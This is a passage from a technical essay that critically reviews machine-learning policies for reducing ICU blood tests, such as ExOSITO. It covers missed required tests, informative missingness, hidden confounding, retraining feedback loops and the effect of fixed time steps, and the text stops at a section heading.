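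An omitted test does harm by delaying detection. Suppose a patient's potassium starts to climb at a random moment. If the laboratory measures it every eight hours, the climb goes unseen for four hours on average and eight at most. With one test a day, the figures are 12 and 24 hours. Meanwhile the chart still shows the last, normal result, and no laboratory alert appears because there is no new result to trigger one. There is also no order for anyone to question, as there is when a pharmacist sees a wrong drug order.

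### Four kinds of omission

| Omission | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never ordered | The policy cannot choose the test, or the test's price always outweighs its reward | A policy with a menu of ten blood tests cannot ask for a blood culture |
| Ordered late | The policy decides at fixed times, or the record shows a change only hours after it began | A patient starts bleeding an hour after the policy has set the day's tests |
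| Dropped because predicted normal | A forecast puts the next result in the normal range or close to the last one | Haemoglobin has been steady for three days, and then an ulcer bleeds |
| Dropped because rare in the data | Clinicians seldom ordered the test for similar patients, or the danger seldom occurred | A sedative starts to damage a patient's muscles, which happens to very few people |

A needed test can be omitted for several reasons at once. Some tests are especially easy to neglect because they appear less often in the records. The MIMIC-IV data that Ji and colleagues prepared contain 272,244 haemoglobin results but only 28,772 for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Rare dangers are also hard to forecast. A model trained to minimise its average error reduces that error most by predicting ordinary patients accurately, so it tends to predict the usual course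 even for the few patients who are about to depart from it.

### Ten tests, a forecast and a list of rules

Ji and colleagues built clinical rules into ExOSITO's training to keep it from omitting needed tests. Once a day, the policy chooses from ten tests: a complete blood count, electrolytes (which include potassium), a calcium profile, INR (a measure of clotting), a liver profile, lactate, arterial blood gas, creatinine, troponin, and creatine kinase (which rises when muscle breaks down). It uses the patient's recent history and a 24-hour forecast of vital signs, treatments and test results to give each test a probability, and orders those above 0.5. Clinicians can see the forecast, so if the policy recommends a blood count, they can check whether haemoglobin is forecast to fall.

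The team drew up 39 rules with senior physicians. After a transfusion, for example, the rules call for a blood count, electrolytes and INR. Potassium above 5 or below 3.5 calls for electrolytes. A 25% increase in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure calls for a blood count, a liver profile, troponin and lactate. For each patient, a program works out which tests the rules call for. These tests form the rule-based minimum, and adding the tests the clinicians ordered gives a maximum.

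Training then maximises a utility:

g = ΔX − β₁L − β₂C

ΔX is this system's measure of information. For each test ordered, it adds the predicted change in the average result to the larger of the predicted changes in the highest and lowest results. C is the price of the ordered tests as a share of the price of all ten. Creatinine costs $1.50 and a blood gas $18.62. L counts departures from the two limits. It adds one point for each required test the policy leaves out and one for each test the policy orders that neither the rules nor the clinicians called for. β₁ and β₂ are the weights on L and C.

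An INR test costs $18, about 17% of the price of the full set. If the forecast shows no change, ordering the test earns no points for information and loses 0.17 points when β₂ is 1. For a patient on a blood thinner, a rule requires the test, and omitting it loses 1 point when β₁ is 1, so ordering it scores higher. If no rule requires the test, the policy scores higher by omitting it, even if the clinicians ordered it.

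Finally, Ji and colleagues added an overlap constraint:

f(π(x), x) ≥ ε

Here x is the patient's data, π(x) is the set of tests that the policy selects, and f is a second model's estimate of how typical that set was of clinicians' orders for similar patients. The threshold ε is the fifth percentile of f in the training data. The constraint is meant to keep the policy close to decisions that the records contain. Training discourages violations of the constraint and the rules through an adjustable penalty, but does not rule them out. The policy does not look up the rules when it is used on the ward.

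### Required tests that the policy missed

The results do not support the published abstract's claim that the policy cuts costs "without omitting any vital lab orders". In the table below, "missed tests" is the number of required tests left out per patient per day.

| Source of orders | Missed, MIMIC-IV | Missed, HiRID | Cost, MIMIC-IV | Cost, HiRID | ΔX, MIMIC-IV | ΔX, HiRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
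| Recorded clinicians | 1.24 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Policy with overlap constraint | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 1.01 |
| Policy without the constraint | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 1.08 |
| Rules alone | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

In a unit with 20 patients, 0.67 missed tests per patient comes to about 13 a day. Reading "vital" narrowly does not make the abstract accurate, because Ji and colleagues describe this figure as the essential tests missed. The results do support the more modest claim that the policy missed about half as many required tests as the recorded clinicians did.

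Even that comparison favours the policy somewhat. Ji and colleagues attribute the clinicians' shortfall to differences in timing and to the ends of stays, so some of the "missed" tests may have been done just outside the 24-hour window or become unnecessary when the patient left. Clinicians also never agreed to the rules and seem not to have followed some of them, so a policy trained on the rules will follow them more often. One rule, for example, calls for a creatine kinase test whenever a patient receives propofol, a common sedative that in rare cases damages muscle. The MIMIC-IV data contain 281,361 entries for propofol but 35,863 creatine kinase results.

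The overlap constraint raised omissions on MIMIC-IV from 0.34 to 0.67, although it was meant to make the policy more reliable. This is partly because the constrained policy ordered fewer tests of every kind, as its lower cost shows. The constraint also steers the policy towards sets of tests that clinicians commonly ordered, and those sets often lacked required tests. So the policy can omit a test because it was rare in the data, even when a rule requires it.

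Poor forecasting explains few of the missed and surplus tests. When Ji and colleagues gave the policy the true values for the next 24 hours instead of the forecast, departures from the limits fell by only 6%.

### Following the rules alone

The rules alone missed no tests, because they define which tests count as missed. They also cost less than the constrained policy on both datasets, but their ΔX was about 12% lower on MIMIC-IV and 39% lower on HiRID. ΔX adds up over the tests ordered, so ordering more tests tends to raise it. The difference in ΔX per unit of cost was smaller, with 0.60 for the rules and 0.64 for the policy on MIMIC-IV, and 1.77 and 1.94 on HiRID.

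Ji and colleagues tested policies with both weights in the utility set to 1. The rules alone clearly outscored the constrained policy on this utility, which is the policy's own objective. On MIMIC-IV, the rules scored −0.25, the constrained policy −1.40 and the clinicians −1.50. On HiRID, the scores were 0.27, −0.40 and −0.57.

The rules had an unfair advantage, though, because they also apply to events in the coming day. Nobody knows at 06:00 that a patient's haemoglobin will fall below 7 that afternoon. Ji and colleagues therefore treat the rules as privileged information, available in training but not at the bedside. A hospital could instead apply the rules to past data and the forecast. The policy did nearly as well with the forecast as with what actually happened, and the rules might too, but the comparison does not test this. Ji and colleagues plan to compare their system with rule-based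 decision support in a silent trial, in which the system would run on data from current patients with its output hidden from the staff treating them.

A hospital could also enforce the rules by letting the policy choose tests and then adding any required ones it left out. That would remove the small savings in the main experiments, which came only from omitting required tests. If the 0.67 missed tests are of average price, adding them raises the cost from 0.66 to about 0.73 on MIMIC-IV, where the clinicians' cost is 0.67, and from 0.52 to about 0.57 on HiRID, where it is 0.55.

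The main experiments covered heavily tested patients, with at least five test results in each 24 hours. Ji and colleagues also tried a more realistic version that included patients with as few as one test in 48 hours. In that version, the policy missed 0.22 required tests a day at a cost of 0.28, and the clinicians missed 1.12 at a cost of 0.33. Adding the policy's missed tests would raise its cost to about 0.30, still slightly below the clinicians' cost. The rules alone cost 0.18.

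Rules also matter within the learned policy. When Ji and colleagues trained it without them, it missed about 56% more required tests at the same total cost. It ordered cheap tests such as creatinine and creatine kinase and avoided blood gases, INR and troponin. For three of the ten tests, Ji and colleagues then replaced the clinical rules with a rule to order whatever the clinicians had ordered. The policy ordered 37% more of those three tests and 23% fewer of the other seven. They had meant to show that loose rules bring back overtesting, but the result also suggests that a stricter rule for one test can lead the policy to drop others.

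### What the count of missed tests leaves out

A dropped test counts as an omission only if a rule requires it, so the count leaves out tests that clinicians order on judgement. Suppose a clinician orders lactate because a patient looks grey and has cold hands, and no rule covers this. If the policy drops the test, the count of missed tests stays at zero, the cost falls and the utility may rise.

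The utility also weights missed and surplus tests equally, counting each as one point in L. A surplus creatinine test costs $1.50 and perhaps uses a few drops of blood from a sample the nurse is drawing anyway, while a missed troponin test could delay the treatment of a heart attack. The equal weighting affects how the totals compare. On MIMIC-IV, the constrained policy's 0.67 missed and 0.49 surplus tests add up to 1.16. The clinicians' total of 1.24 consists entirely of missed tests, because the maximum includes everything they ordered and so they cannot have a surplus.

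An average of 0.67 missed tests per patient could mean that two patients in three each miss one minor test, or that one patient in ten misses nearly seven. The average counts a missed creatine kinase test in a stable patient the same as a missed electrolyte test in a patient whose potassium was 6.5 yesterday. It also excludes delays. The policy plans a whole day at once, so a test needed at 08:00 counts as ordered even if the nurse draws the blood at 20:00.

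The rules need checking. As printed, one requires a calcium profile if phosphate is "greater than 0.6 or greater than 1.8", which applies to nearly every patient with a normal phosphate but does not apply to one with a dangerously low value. The lower limit was probably meant to read "less than 0.6". Another rule calls for a blood count when platelets are below 30 or above 600,000. The lower limit is in thousands and the upper one is in single platelets, so the upper limit will never apply if the hospital's software records platelets in thousands. The creatinine threshold of 150 is in units common in Canada, but the average creatinine in the Boston data of Cheng and colleagues was 1.5, so that rule would never apply there unless someone converted the units. These errors may exist only in the printed list, which a reviewer can check against the released code. But a hospital that relies on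 rules as its last protection should test each one on patients just above and just below its threshold.

About half of the 39 rules depend on an earlier laboratory result, so even a correct rule can fail when that result is missing. For example, the rule for potassium above 5 cannot apply if nobody has measured the patient's potassium. Omitting one test can therefore prevent a rule from requiring a later test.

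### A daily minimum

The system of Cheng and colleagues has a fallback that suggests a test after 24 hours without a recommendation. This helps whatever the reason for the omission, including reasons nobody foresaw, and it gives the rules fresh results. But the fallback covers only the four tests in that system, and 24 hours is a long wait for a fast-changing value such as lactate. Rules can respond sooner, but only to situations their writers anticipated. A hospital therefore has reason to use both the fallback and the rules, with a different maximum interval for each test.

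### Letting the model abstain

Another safeguard is to let a model recommend dropping a test only when it is confident. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-based laboratory test reduction recommendation algorithm*, built such a model for haemoglobin using 62,479 hospital stays in Houston. It recommends cancelling the next test if it predicts that haemoglobin will be above the lower limit of normal, predicts no fall from normal to abnormal, and has confidence above a threshold. Otherwise, including when it is unsure, it leaves the test in place for the clinician to decide. ExOSITO, by contrast, leaves any test with a probability below 0.5 off its list.

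Huang and colleagues trained versions of the model that considered different shares of the tests. The last column below is an estimate that assumes the "normal" predictions were as accurate for the dropped tests as for all the tests considered. The true numbers may be lower, since the model dropped a test only if it also predicted that the result would be stable.

| Target share of tests considered | Tests dropped per 1,000 | "Normal" predictions that were correct | Low results among the dropped tests |
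|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31 | 78% | about 7 |
| 80% | 49 | 82% | about 9 |
| 85% | 99 | 74% | about 25 |
| 90% | 117 | 65% | about 41 |
| 100% | 175 | 59% | about 71 |

Huang and colleagues considered the 85% version a good compromise. It omits 50 more tests per 1,000 than the 80% version, and about 17 of those would have shown low haemoglobin. Many of these omissions would do no harm, because most patients in intensive care are anaemic and a value just below the lower limit of normal (12 g/dL for women, 14 g/dL for men) rarely changes their treatment. The figures do not separate these omissions from those in patients who were bleeding.

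Huang and colleagues excluded stays with a systolic blood pressure below 90 to study stable patients, so their evaluation also leaves out the patients most at risk. They warn that the model may not recognise situations such as surgery or coughing up blood. The model's confidence estimates also did not transfer fully to another hospital. On the older Boston data, the version meant to consider 75% of tests considered about 90%, so it abstained less often than intended among unfamiliar patients. Cancelling a haemoglobin test alone may not spare the patient a blood draw, because haemoglobin is usually part of a complete blood count.

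When a system can abstain, a low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in one group of patients. In *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026), a system gathered heart-tracing data step by step and could decline to give a diagnosis. It answered for 71.2% of patients and was wrong for 7.4% of those, which met its target of at most 10%. But it answered for only 53.5% of patients with a heart attack, and about a third of those answers were wrong. Among the other patients it was right 98.5% of the time. A laboratory system could likewise meet an overall error limit while often being wrong about patients with abnormal results.

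### How many abnormal results a model misses

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal results that a model correctly predicts to be abnormal. If a hospital drops every test that the model predicts to be normal, the number of abnormal results it misses is

missed = N × a × (1 − s)

where N is the number of tests, a is the share that would be abnormal, and s is the sensitivity.

In *Reducing ICU blood draws with artificial intelligence* (2012), Cismondi, Fialho and colleagues predicted the results of seven tests for 1,092 intensive care patients with bleeding in the gut. Sensitivity ranged from 0.82 to 0.90, which they called satisfactory. Valderrama and colleagues cite the Brazilian unit where 48.8% of results were normal, which gives a rough base rate of abnormal results, a, of about 0.51. Specificity, the share of normal results that the model correctly predicts, determines how many tests the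 hospital saves. The table applies these figures to 1,000 tests of each kind.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal tests saved | Abnormal results missed | Abnormal share of dropped tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.82 | 0.77 | 376 | 92 | 20% |
| Haemoglobin | 0.85 | 0.81 | 395 | 77 | 16% |
| Platelets | 0.90 | 0.85 | 415 | 51 | 11% |

A unit that would otherwise run 20 lactate tests a day would miss almost two abnormal results daily. This number depends heavily on how often results are abnormal. If only one lactate result in ten were abnormal, the same model would miss 18 abnormal results per 1,000 tests, and 2.5% of the dropped tests would have been abnormal. A model that is acceptable for stable patients on a general ward can therefore be dangerous in intensive care, even if its sensitivity is the same.

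Developers can raise sensitivity by dropping fewer tests, but the number of tests avoided shrinks quickly. *Shall we repeat?* studied children who had blood tests in the community before coming to an emergency department. A model predicted whether repeating a test would show an important change. At its most accurate setting, it was right about 90% of the time for blood counts and blood chemistry and about 80% for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. When the threshold was set so that the model missed no needed repeat, accuracy fell to 75% for blood counts, 68% for blood chemistry and 56% for C-reactive protein.

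A model can be highly accurate and still miss needed tests. Only 7–19% of the repeats were justified, so a rule that never repeats a test would be right 81–93% of the time and miss every needed repeat. A model that misses no needed tests in one dataset may still miss some in later patients. If it catches all of 100 needed tests, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

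### Predicted values in place of a blood draw

Some models estimate the test result itself. Mamandipoor and colleagues produced hourly estimates for 18 blood gas and metabolic results. Average errors were 31–33% smaller for the blood gas results and 15–21% smaller for the metabolic panel than when the last result was assumed to still hold. Estimates of calcium and total carbon dioxide improved very little.

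A model can have a smaller average error and still miss dangerous values. Suppose it estimates a potassium of 4.5 for a patient whose true value is 6.8. In a group of 100 patients, that error adds only 0.023 to the average, and slightly better estimates for the other 99 would offset it. To judge whether estimates could replace blood draws, a hospital would need to know how often the model estimates abnormal results as normal for each test, and how large those errors are.

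Showing estimates to staff would also make omitted tests harder to notice. Mamandipoor and colleagues combined measured and estimated values into a smooth curve. If a ward screen displayed that curve, a nurse would see a plausible current potassium value and might not notice that nobody had measured potassium since the day before. Mamandipoor and colleagues write that the estimates were not intended to replace clinically indicated tests, and that using them that way would first require formal comparison with measured values and a trial on live patients. The estimates have safer uses. They improved forecasts of which patients would need dialysis, and a sudden change in an estimate could prompt staff to draw blood sooner.

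Wang (2026), in *Deconfounded Bellman Planning for Budgeted Active Feature Acquisition*, tested a system that chooses which blood panels to draw, if any, so that a second model can predict events such as deterioration or kidney injury. On records from 77 hospitals in the United States and China, it ordered no blood draw in 34–43% of the time windows studied. Wang set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of events and counted the events that fell below it. At American hospitals new to the system, the model missed 48.6 events per 1,000 windows without a blood draw, compared with 51.1 for a version that used every available panel. The figures were 55.5 and 57.7 for the Boston data, and 41.0 and 39.3 for deterioration at a Chinese heart hospital.

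Wang describes this as preserved safety. The comparison shows that skipping the draws barely worsened this model's predictions. But the model used as the standard also missed about one event per 20 windows, and it uses test results only to update a risk score. Like the mortality forecast in the 2019 Toronto system, that score may barely respond to dangers that clinicians treat well, such as high potassium.

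## What past ordering records hide, and how a new policy changes the data

Every count of missed tests depends on results that clinicians chose to obtain, and their reasons are often not recorded. In one invented case, a nurse washing a patient notices that the skin over his knees has turned blotchy and purple. This is mottling, a sign that too little blood may be reaching the skin. She tells the doctor, who orders a lactate test, and the result is high. The record shows a steady heart rate, a normal blood pressure, the lactate order and the high result, but nothing about his skin.

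The data a program learns from can show a high lactate in a patient who looked stable, but not why a clinician ordered the test. Clinicians test when they are worried, so whether a test was done carries information about the patient even without the result. Statisticians call this informative missingness.

### How much an order reveals

Having a laboratory test can itself be a strong clue to a patient's survival. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) checked which of the 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year were alive three years later. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, patients who had the test differed in survival from those who did not, whatever the result and after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were less likely to survive, and blood gases were among the strongest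 signals. For the other 22, such as cholesterol tests, which doctors order at routine check-ups, they were more likely to survive.

Agniel and colleagues then compared how well each test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test) worked as predictors. Timing or result improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them. Patients with a normal white cell count taken at 4 am had a lower survival rate (85.4%) than those with an abnormally high count taken at 4 pm (91.4%), probably because doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am for people who are well.

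The 4 am effect probably does not carry over to intensive care. Agniel and colleagues studied outpatients and inpatients together, and the setting explained part of the link between the hour of a test and survival. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, hospitals routinely collect samples in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. In an ICU, a 4 am test is mostly routine, and an extra test at 3 pm is more likely to mean that someone was worried. The review also describes a daily rise and fall in the glucose records of critically ill patients. Later work traced at least part of this pattern to more frequent sampling of sicker patients, though researchers had first attributed it to a biological rhythm.

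Whether a test's timing or its result better predicts survival also depends on the test. Timing was the better predictor for white cell count, creatinine, urea and potassium, while the result was better for lactate, haemoglobin and troponin.

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on the first 48 hours of 7,762 ICU stays in Boston to predict death in hospital. Some models used only measured values and their trends, while others also used the number and timing of measurements. On later patients from the same hospital, adding this information raised the share of patient pairs ranked correctly from 87.0% to 87.6%. The number and timing of measurements therefore carry extra information in intensive care too, but the gain is small once a model has the measured values and their trends.

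### Two assumptions that intensive care breaks

Methods that learn from records usually assume something about why results are missing. *Missing at random* means that, among patients with the same recorded data, the chance of a test does not depend on the value it would show. For lactate:

P(tested | record, lactate) = P(tested | record)

*No unobserved confounding* means that nothing outside the record influenced both the decision to order a test and what the test would show or achieve. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) describes a common way this assumption fails, which is that a doctor bases an order on information missing from the database. The paper also shows that the two assumptions are equivalent if measuring a value does not change it. In intensive care, measuring often does change later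 values, because a high lactate result prompts treatment that alters the next one.

The mottled skin breaks both assumptions. Suppose that 1,000 patients have identical records, and that 200 of them have mottled skin.

| Invented figures | Mottled skin | Normal skin | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Patients with high lactate | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Patients the clinicians tested | 180 | 160 | 340 |
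| High results found | 108 | 8 | 116 |
| High lactates nobody measured | 12 | 32 | 44 |

Clinicians tested 73% of the patients with a high lactate and 27% of the others, although the two groups had the same records. As a result, 34% of the tested patients had a high lactate, compared with 7% of the untested.

Suppose a policy with no information about patients' skin replaces the clinicians, with the same budget of 340 tests. The records contain no basis for choosing one patient over another, so assume it picks at random. It finds about 54 high results, compared with the clinicians' 116. Anyone who assumed no unobserved confounding would expect it to find 116, because 34% of the recorded tests on such patients came back high. The number of useful results would fall by more than half, and nothing in the data would show this in advance.

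An ICU has many such hidden reasons. A surgeon may mention heavy bleeding during an operation, a daughter may say that her father is not making sense, or a doctor may remember a similar patient who died. Some of this reaches the nursing notes, perhaps hours later and in free text that most ordering policies do not use. Other hidden reasons do not harm the analysis. If a short-staffed laboratory tests fewer patients one night, the reason for the missing results is unrelated to anyone's lactate.

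Ji and colleagues state that ExOSITO relies on both assumptions. They treat their 71 or so recorded features as complete, but concede that unobserved confounding is "inevitable given the complexity of the ICU environment". For example, clinicians helped them list the features that clinicians consider in daily practice, but the Boston data had no record of some of these, such as ultrasound scans. They also note that their assumption could fail when a drug has a strong effect that lasts over several later decisions. They plan to add more clinically verified features, but this helps only with facts that someone recorded.

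In ExOSITO, much of the harm would come from the forecast, which learns test values only from patients whom clinicians tested. The written rules offer some protection because they do not come from the ordering data, but about half of them apply only when there is an earlier result.

An even stronger assumption, *missing completely at random*, is that test orders had nothing to do with the patients' condition. Many measurements in the records share a time stamp, so Chang and colleagues treated every sequence of them as equally likely. According to von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings*, this shortcut gives unbiased estimates only if the data are missing completely at random. That assumption does not hold in an ICU, where clinicians order tests based on the patient's condition.

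Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, prove that when the decision to test depends on the quantity being tested, nobody can recover its distribution among untested patients from the records alone. So no method can cleanly separate the information in a lactate record that comes from the patient's body from the information that comes from the clinician's decision. Analysts often mix the two further by filling an empty lactate field with a code such as −1, so that the field's value also shows whether anyone ordered the test.

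### What changes when the policy places the orders

Chang and colleagues deliberately gave their mortality network a flag for each measurement that shows whether anyone took it. The network also receives the measured value, or the average value if nobody took the measurement. In old records, a flag showing that lactate was measured partly reflects a clinician's concern about the patient, but once a policy decides which tests to order, the flag reflects only the policy's choice.

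The flag may also distort training, which rewards any rise in the predicted risk of death. Adding a lactate result changes both the value and the flag. If the network has learned that patients with a lactate test die more often, ordering the test can raise the prediction even when the result is ordinary. Part of the reward would then come from imitating worried clinicians. Chang and colleagues did not measure how large this part is, but they could by switching the flag while holding the value at its average.

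The same 1,000 patients illustrate how the data shift after deployment. Suppose, for simplicity, that patients with a high lactate later deteriorate and the others do not. A model trained on the old data predicts a 7% risk of deterioration for an untested patient with this record. When the new policy chooses whom to test without considering the appearance of their skin, 16% of the untested patients have a high lactate. The model still predicts 7%, so it now underestimates the risk, even though neither the patients nor the disease has changed.

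Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated 20,000 people to show the effect. About half lacked a measurement, and they were at lower risk. A model with a missingness flag did better than one trained on complete data, because the flag also reflected an unrecorded risk factor. The model with the flag predicted a risk of about 20% for people with no measurement. Groenwold then applied it to new people whose measurements were missing purely by chance. Their true average risk was about 34%, and the model became much worse at telling high risk from low.

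*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for this kind of change, in which clinicians change what they record and when, but the population and its outcomes stay the same. It can happen without any ordering policy. For example, *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections, describes a hospital that starts requiring nurses to tick a box for routine checks, after which an empty box may no longer be informative. In that study, the methods for filling gaps performed about equally well with and without missingness flags, which suggests that developers can sometimes leave the flags out with little loss of performance.

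Leaving them out will not always be enough, because the pattern of testing also affects trends, averages and the age of the latest value. Pike deleted the last 12 hours of measurements from patients' records and compared the increase in error with the increase from deleting the same number of measurements at random. The extra error was more than four times as large for models that used timing as for models that used only values and trends, but both kinds of model got worse.

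### Alerts and severity scores that read the same record

Other hospital software also uses the record. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) logged predictions for 212 patients over 114 days from BEACON, a system that warns of failing circulation or breathing, in an ICU in Bern. The predicted risk fell as the time since the last laboratory result grew from under 2 hours to over 22, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Bedside staff could not see this fault. The predicted risk probably fell because long gaps between tests in the training data belonged mostly to patients who were doing well.

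An ordering policy could make this fault much more common, because it is designed to lengthen those gaps. The alert would then fire less often for patients whose tests the policy had dropped. Noori and colleagues also found that laboratory testing increased after alerts, so a missing alert can remove a prompt to order the test.

When a policy orders fewer tests, severity scores can move in either direction. Programs that calculate the SOFA score of organ failure often count a missing result as normal, so a patient with no recent bilirubin result appears to have a healthy liver. A frailty index based on the share of a patient's laboratory results that are abnormal can rise instead. Suppose 5 of 20 results are abnormal, for an index of 0.25. If a policy drops eight tests that it correctly predicts to be normal, the index becomes 5 out of 12, or 0.42, and the patient looks far frailer with no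 change in health.

*Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index*, a study of ICU patients with sepsis, notes that part of such an index's signal may reflect how intensively clinicians test. When the researchers applied the index at a second hospital, they could include only 328 of 722 eligible patients, and nearly all of those excluded had too few test results. The included patients were sicker and more likely to die, so an index that requires many tests tends to cover the patients clinicians worry about most.

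Before a hospital turns on an ordering policy, it therefore needs a list of every alert, score and report that uses laboratory results. It can then delete from stored records the tests that the policy would drop, rerun each tool and see which outputs change. This would not reproduce changes in treatment, but it would catch a fault like the one in Bern.

### How retraining can preserve an error

Developers often propose to retrain a policy on new data as practice changes. For omitted tests, this can fail in the following way:

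1. The policy stops ordering lactate for patients whose records look stable, including those with mottled skin.
2. In every 1,000 such patients, about 160 have a high lactate with no result to show it.
3. Some recover anyway. Others get worse, and staff test them hours later, after their blood pressure has fallen. The record links the high lactate to low blood pressure and leaves the earlier, stable-looking hours blank.
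4. The hospital retrains the policy. The new data contain almost no lactate results from patients who looked stable, so nothing contradicts the old prediction.
5. An auditor compares predictions with results and finds good agreement, because patients without results cannot enter the comparison.

The feedback loop is weaker if clinicians can still order tests themselves. Their orders add results for some patients the policy did not test, but, as in past records, these are patients a clinician was worried about. If staff come to rely on the policy and order fewer tests on their own, there will be fewer of these results.

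Retraining works better for some tools than for others. When Pike removed measurements and retrained the mortality models on the reduced records, timing became useful again. Those models always have an outcome to learn from, because the hospital records whether a patient died even if no blood tests were done. But a policy that predicts lactate learns from lactate results, so it has no outcome to learn from when the test isn't done.

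### Keeping a random share of tests

One remedy is to run a random sample of the dropped tests anyway. Checking 5% of the 1,000 patients would give 50 results, about 8 of them high, which would be enough to show that these patients are less stable than their records suggest. Random selection works because it is unrelated to the patients' skin, the nurse's worry or anything else outside the record. The software must store the probability of each check so that analysts can count each result as representing 20 dropped tests. Shahin and colleagues recommend deliberately varying orders where possible and giving some tests to every patient. A daily minimum therefore also provides results that do not depend on anyone's suspicion.

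Random checks find common errors sooner than rare ones. Suppose a policy skips ten potassium tests a day in one unit and the hospital checks 5% of them, or one every two days. Collecting 300 checks would take 600 days, and if all 300 were normal, the true share of abnormal results could still be as high as 1%. If a dangerous value occurs once in 1,000 skipped tests, one unit would need years to find a case. Several hospitals could pool their checks, or a hospital could check more often when the forecast is uncertain, as long as every skipped test has some known chance of being checked.

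The ethical concern is that some patients give blood mainly so that the hospital can learn about its software. This concern is modest when clinicians would have ordered the test before the policy arrived, and smaller still when the laboratory can use blood left over from another test. Leftover blood is unsuitable for some tests, such as lactate, which blood cells keep producing in the tube. Patients may also benefit, because staff must see and act on an abnormal result from these checks as they would any other. But many ICU patients cannot consent, and an unexpected abnormal value may lead to treatment they did not need. A hospital should submit the size of the share to an ethics committee and explain the practice to families.

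Randomly withholding tests that clinicians want is much harder to justify. Researchers would learn more about which tests matter, but patients would bear the risk of a missed result, so it needs a proper trial.

Two other remedies require no blood draws. The first is to record whether a clinician, the policy or the lottery ordered each test, so that developers of later models can distinguish software decisions from a clinician's concern. The second is for nurses to record signs such as mottling in a structured form, although this adds to their work at the bedside. Noori and colleagues propose a standard log for each use of a medical model, containing its inputs, outputs and, where possible, what happened next. Such a log would include recommendations to skip a test, which an ordinary record does not contain.

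### Late results and coarse time steps

Chang and colleagues work in half-hour steps and assume that a measurement becomes known at the next step. This is reasonable for a bedside blood gas analyser, but if a central laboratory needs two hours, a test taken at 06:00 has no result until 08:00, four steps later. If the training data record each result at the time of the blood draw, a policy learns to use values that would not yet be available at the bedside, and it looks better informed on old records than it will be in practice. Developers can prevent this by recording each result at the time staff could first read it.

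Fixed time steps can also reverse cause and effect in the data. Suppose blood pressure drops at 10:05 and a doctor orders lactate at 10:15. In an hourly grid, both fall between 10:00 and 11:00. If the policy's input includes everything from that hour, it may include the result of the test the policy is deciding whether to order. The usual way to avoid this is to include only data from the previous hour. Then the doctor appears to have ordered the test for no reason, and the drop in pressure appears to come after the order.

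Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens with insulin. Among MIMIC-IV patients on insulin infusions, they looked for glucose readings that came shortly before a dose change. Fixed time steps reversed the order of the reading and the change in more than 70% of the pairs that fell within the same step. Averaging within a step also hid many episodes of dangerously low or high glucose.

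They then ran a simulated trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. A program standing in for a competent clinician adjusted insulin at irregular intervals, and three learning methods were trained on its records, either with the original times or converted to regular time steps. Policies trained on four-hour steps did worse than the clinician program in every case, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original times. Standard estimates from the regular records hid this by predicting returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved.

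The loss may differ in size for blood tests in real patients, because the simulated intervals were random, whereas ICU staff act sooner when a patient gets worse. The interval itself therefore contains information, which could make fixed steps more harmful in an ICU. Of the 50 medical studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had converted their data to regular steps. Among the ordering systems, Cheng and colleagues used hourly steps and ExOSITO used daily ones. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times and using a form of reinforcement learning that allows steps of different lengths.

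### Other years and other hospitals

A policy trained on MIMIC-IV learns from orders that go back to 2008. Since then, campaigns against routine testing have changed what a missing test means in some units. Where daily panels were automatic, a missing panel was unusual and perhaps a sign that the patient was about to leave, but it is normal in a unit that tests only on request. Ji and colleagues note that older rules on how often staff could order tests may differ from current ones, and that their trained policies do not account for such shifts.

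Differences between hospitals raise the same difficulty. Pike applied the models trained in Boston, unchanged, to 43,878 patients in 204 other American hospitals. Trends in the measured values still improved predictions, but the timing of measurements did not. The models ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly without timing and 81.8% with it. When each hospital counted equally, the models with timing were slightly but measurably worse.

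By contrast, timing improved the predictions of models that Pike trained on the many-hospital data, both in hospitals they had not seen and in Boston. The advantage remained when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients, so the variety of hospitals probably mattered more than the number of patients. This is a good reason to train ordering policies on data from many units, but each policy in the three main systems learned from a single hospital.

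Agreement between hospitals is weaker evidence than it seems, because two hospitals that test the same kind of patient can agree and both be wrong about other patients. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) examines how far a model built on patients who had a particular test applies to everyone it is meant for. Disagreement between hospitals is also hard to interpret. Shahin and colleagues construct an example in which patients with the same summary of their records differ in outcome by 9.6 percentage points between two hospitals, although the disease works identically in both. The difference arises because the hospitals admit different mixes of patients and the summary omits the details that distinguish them. Successful transfer to another hospital supports a policy, but it does not show that the policy has learned which patients need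 a test.

### Patients who get fewer tests

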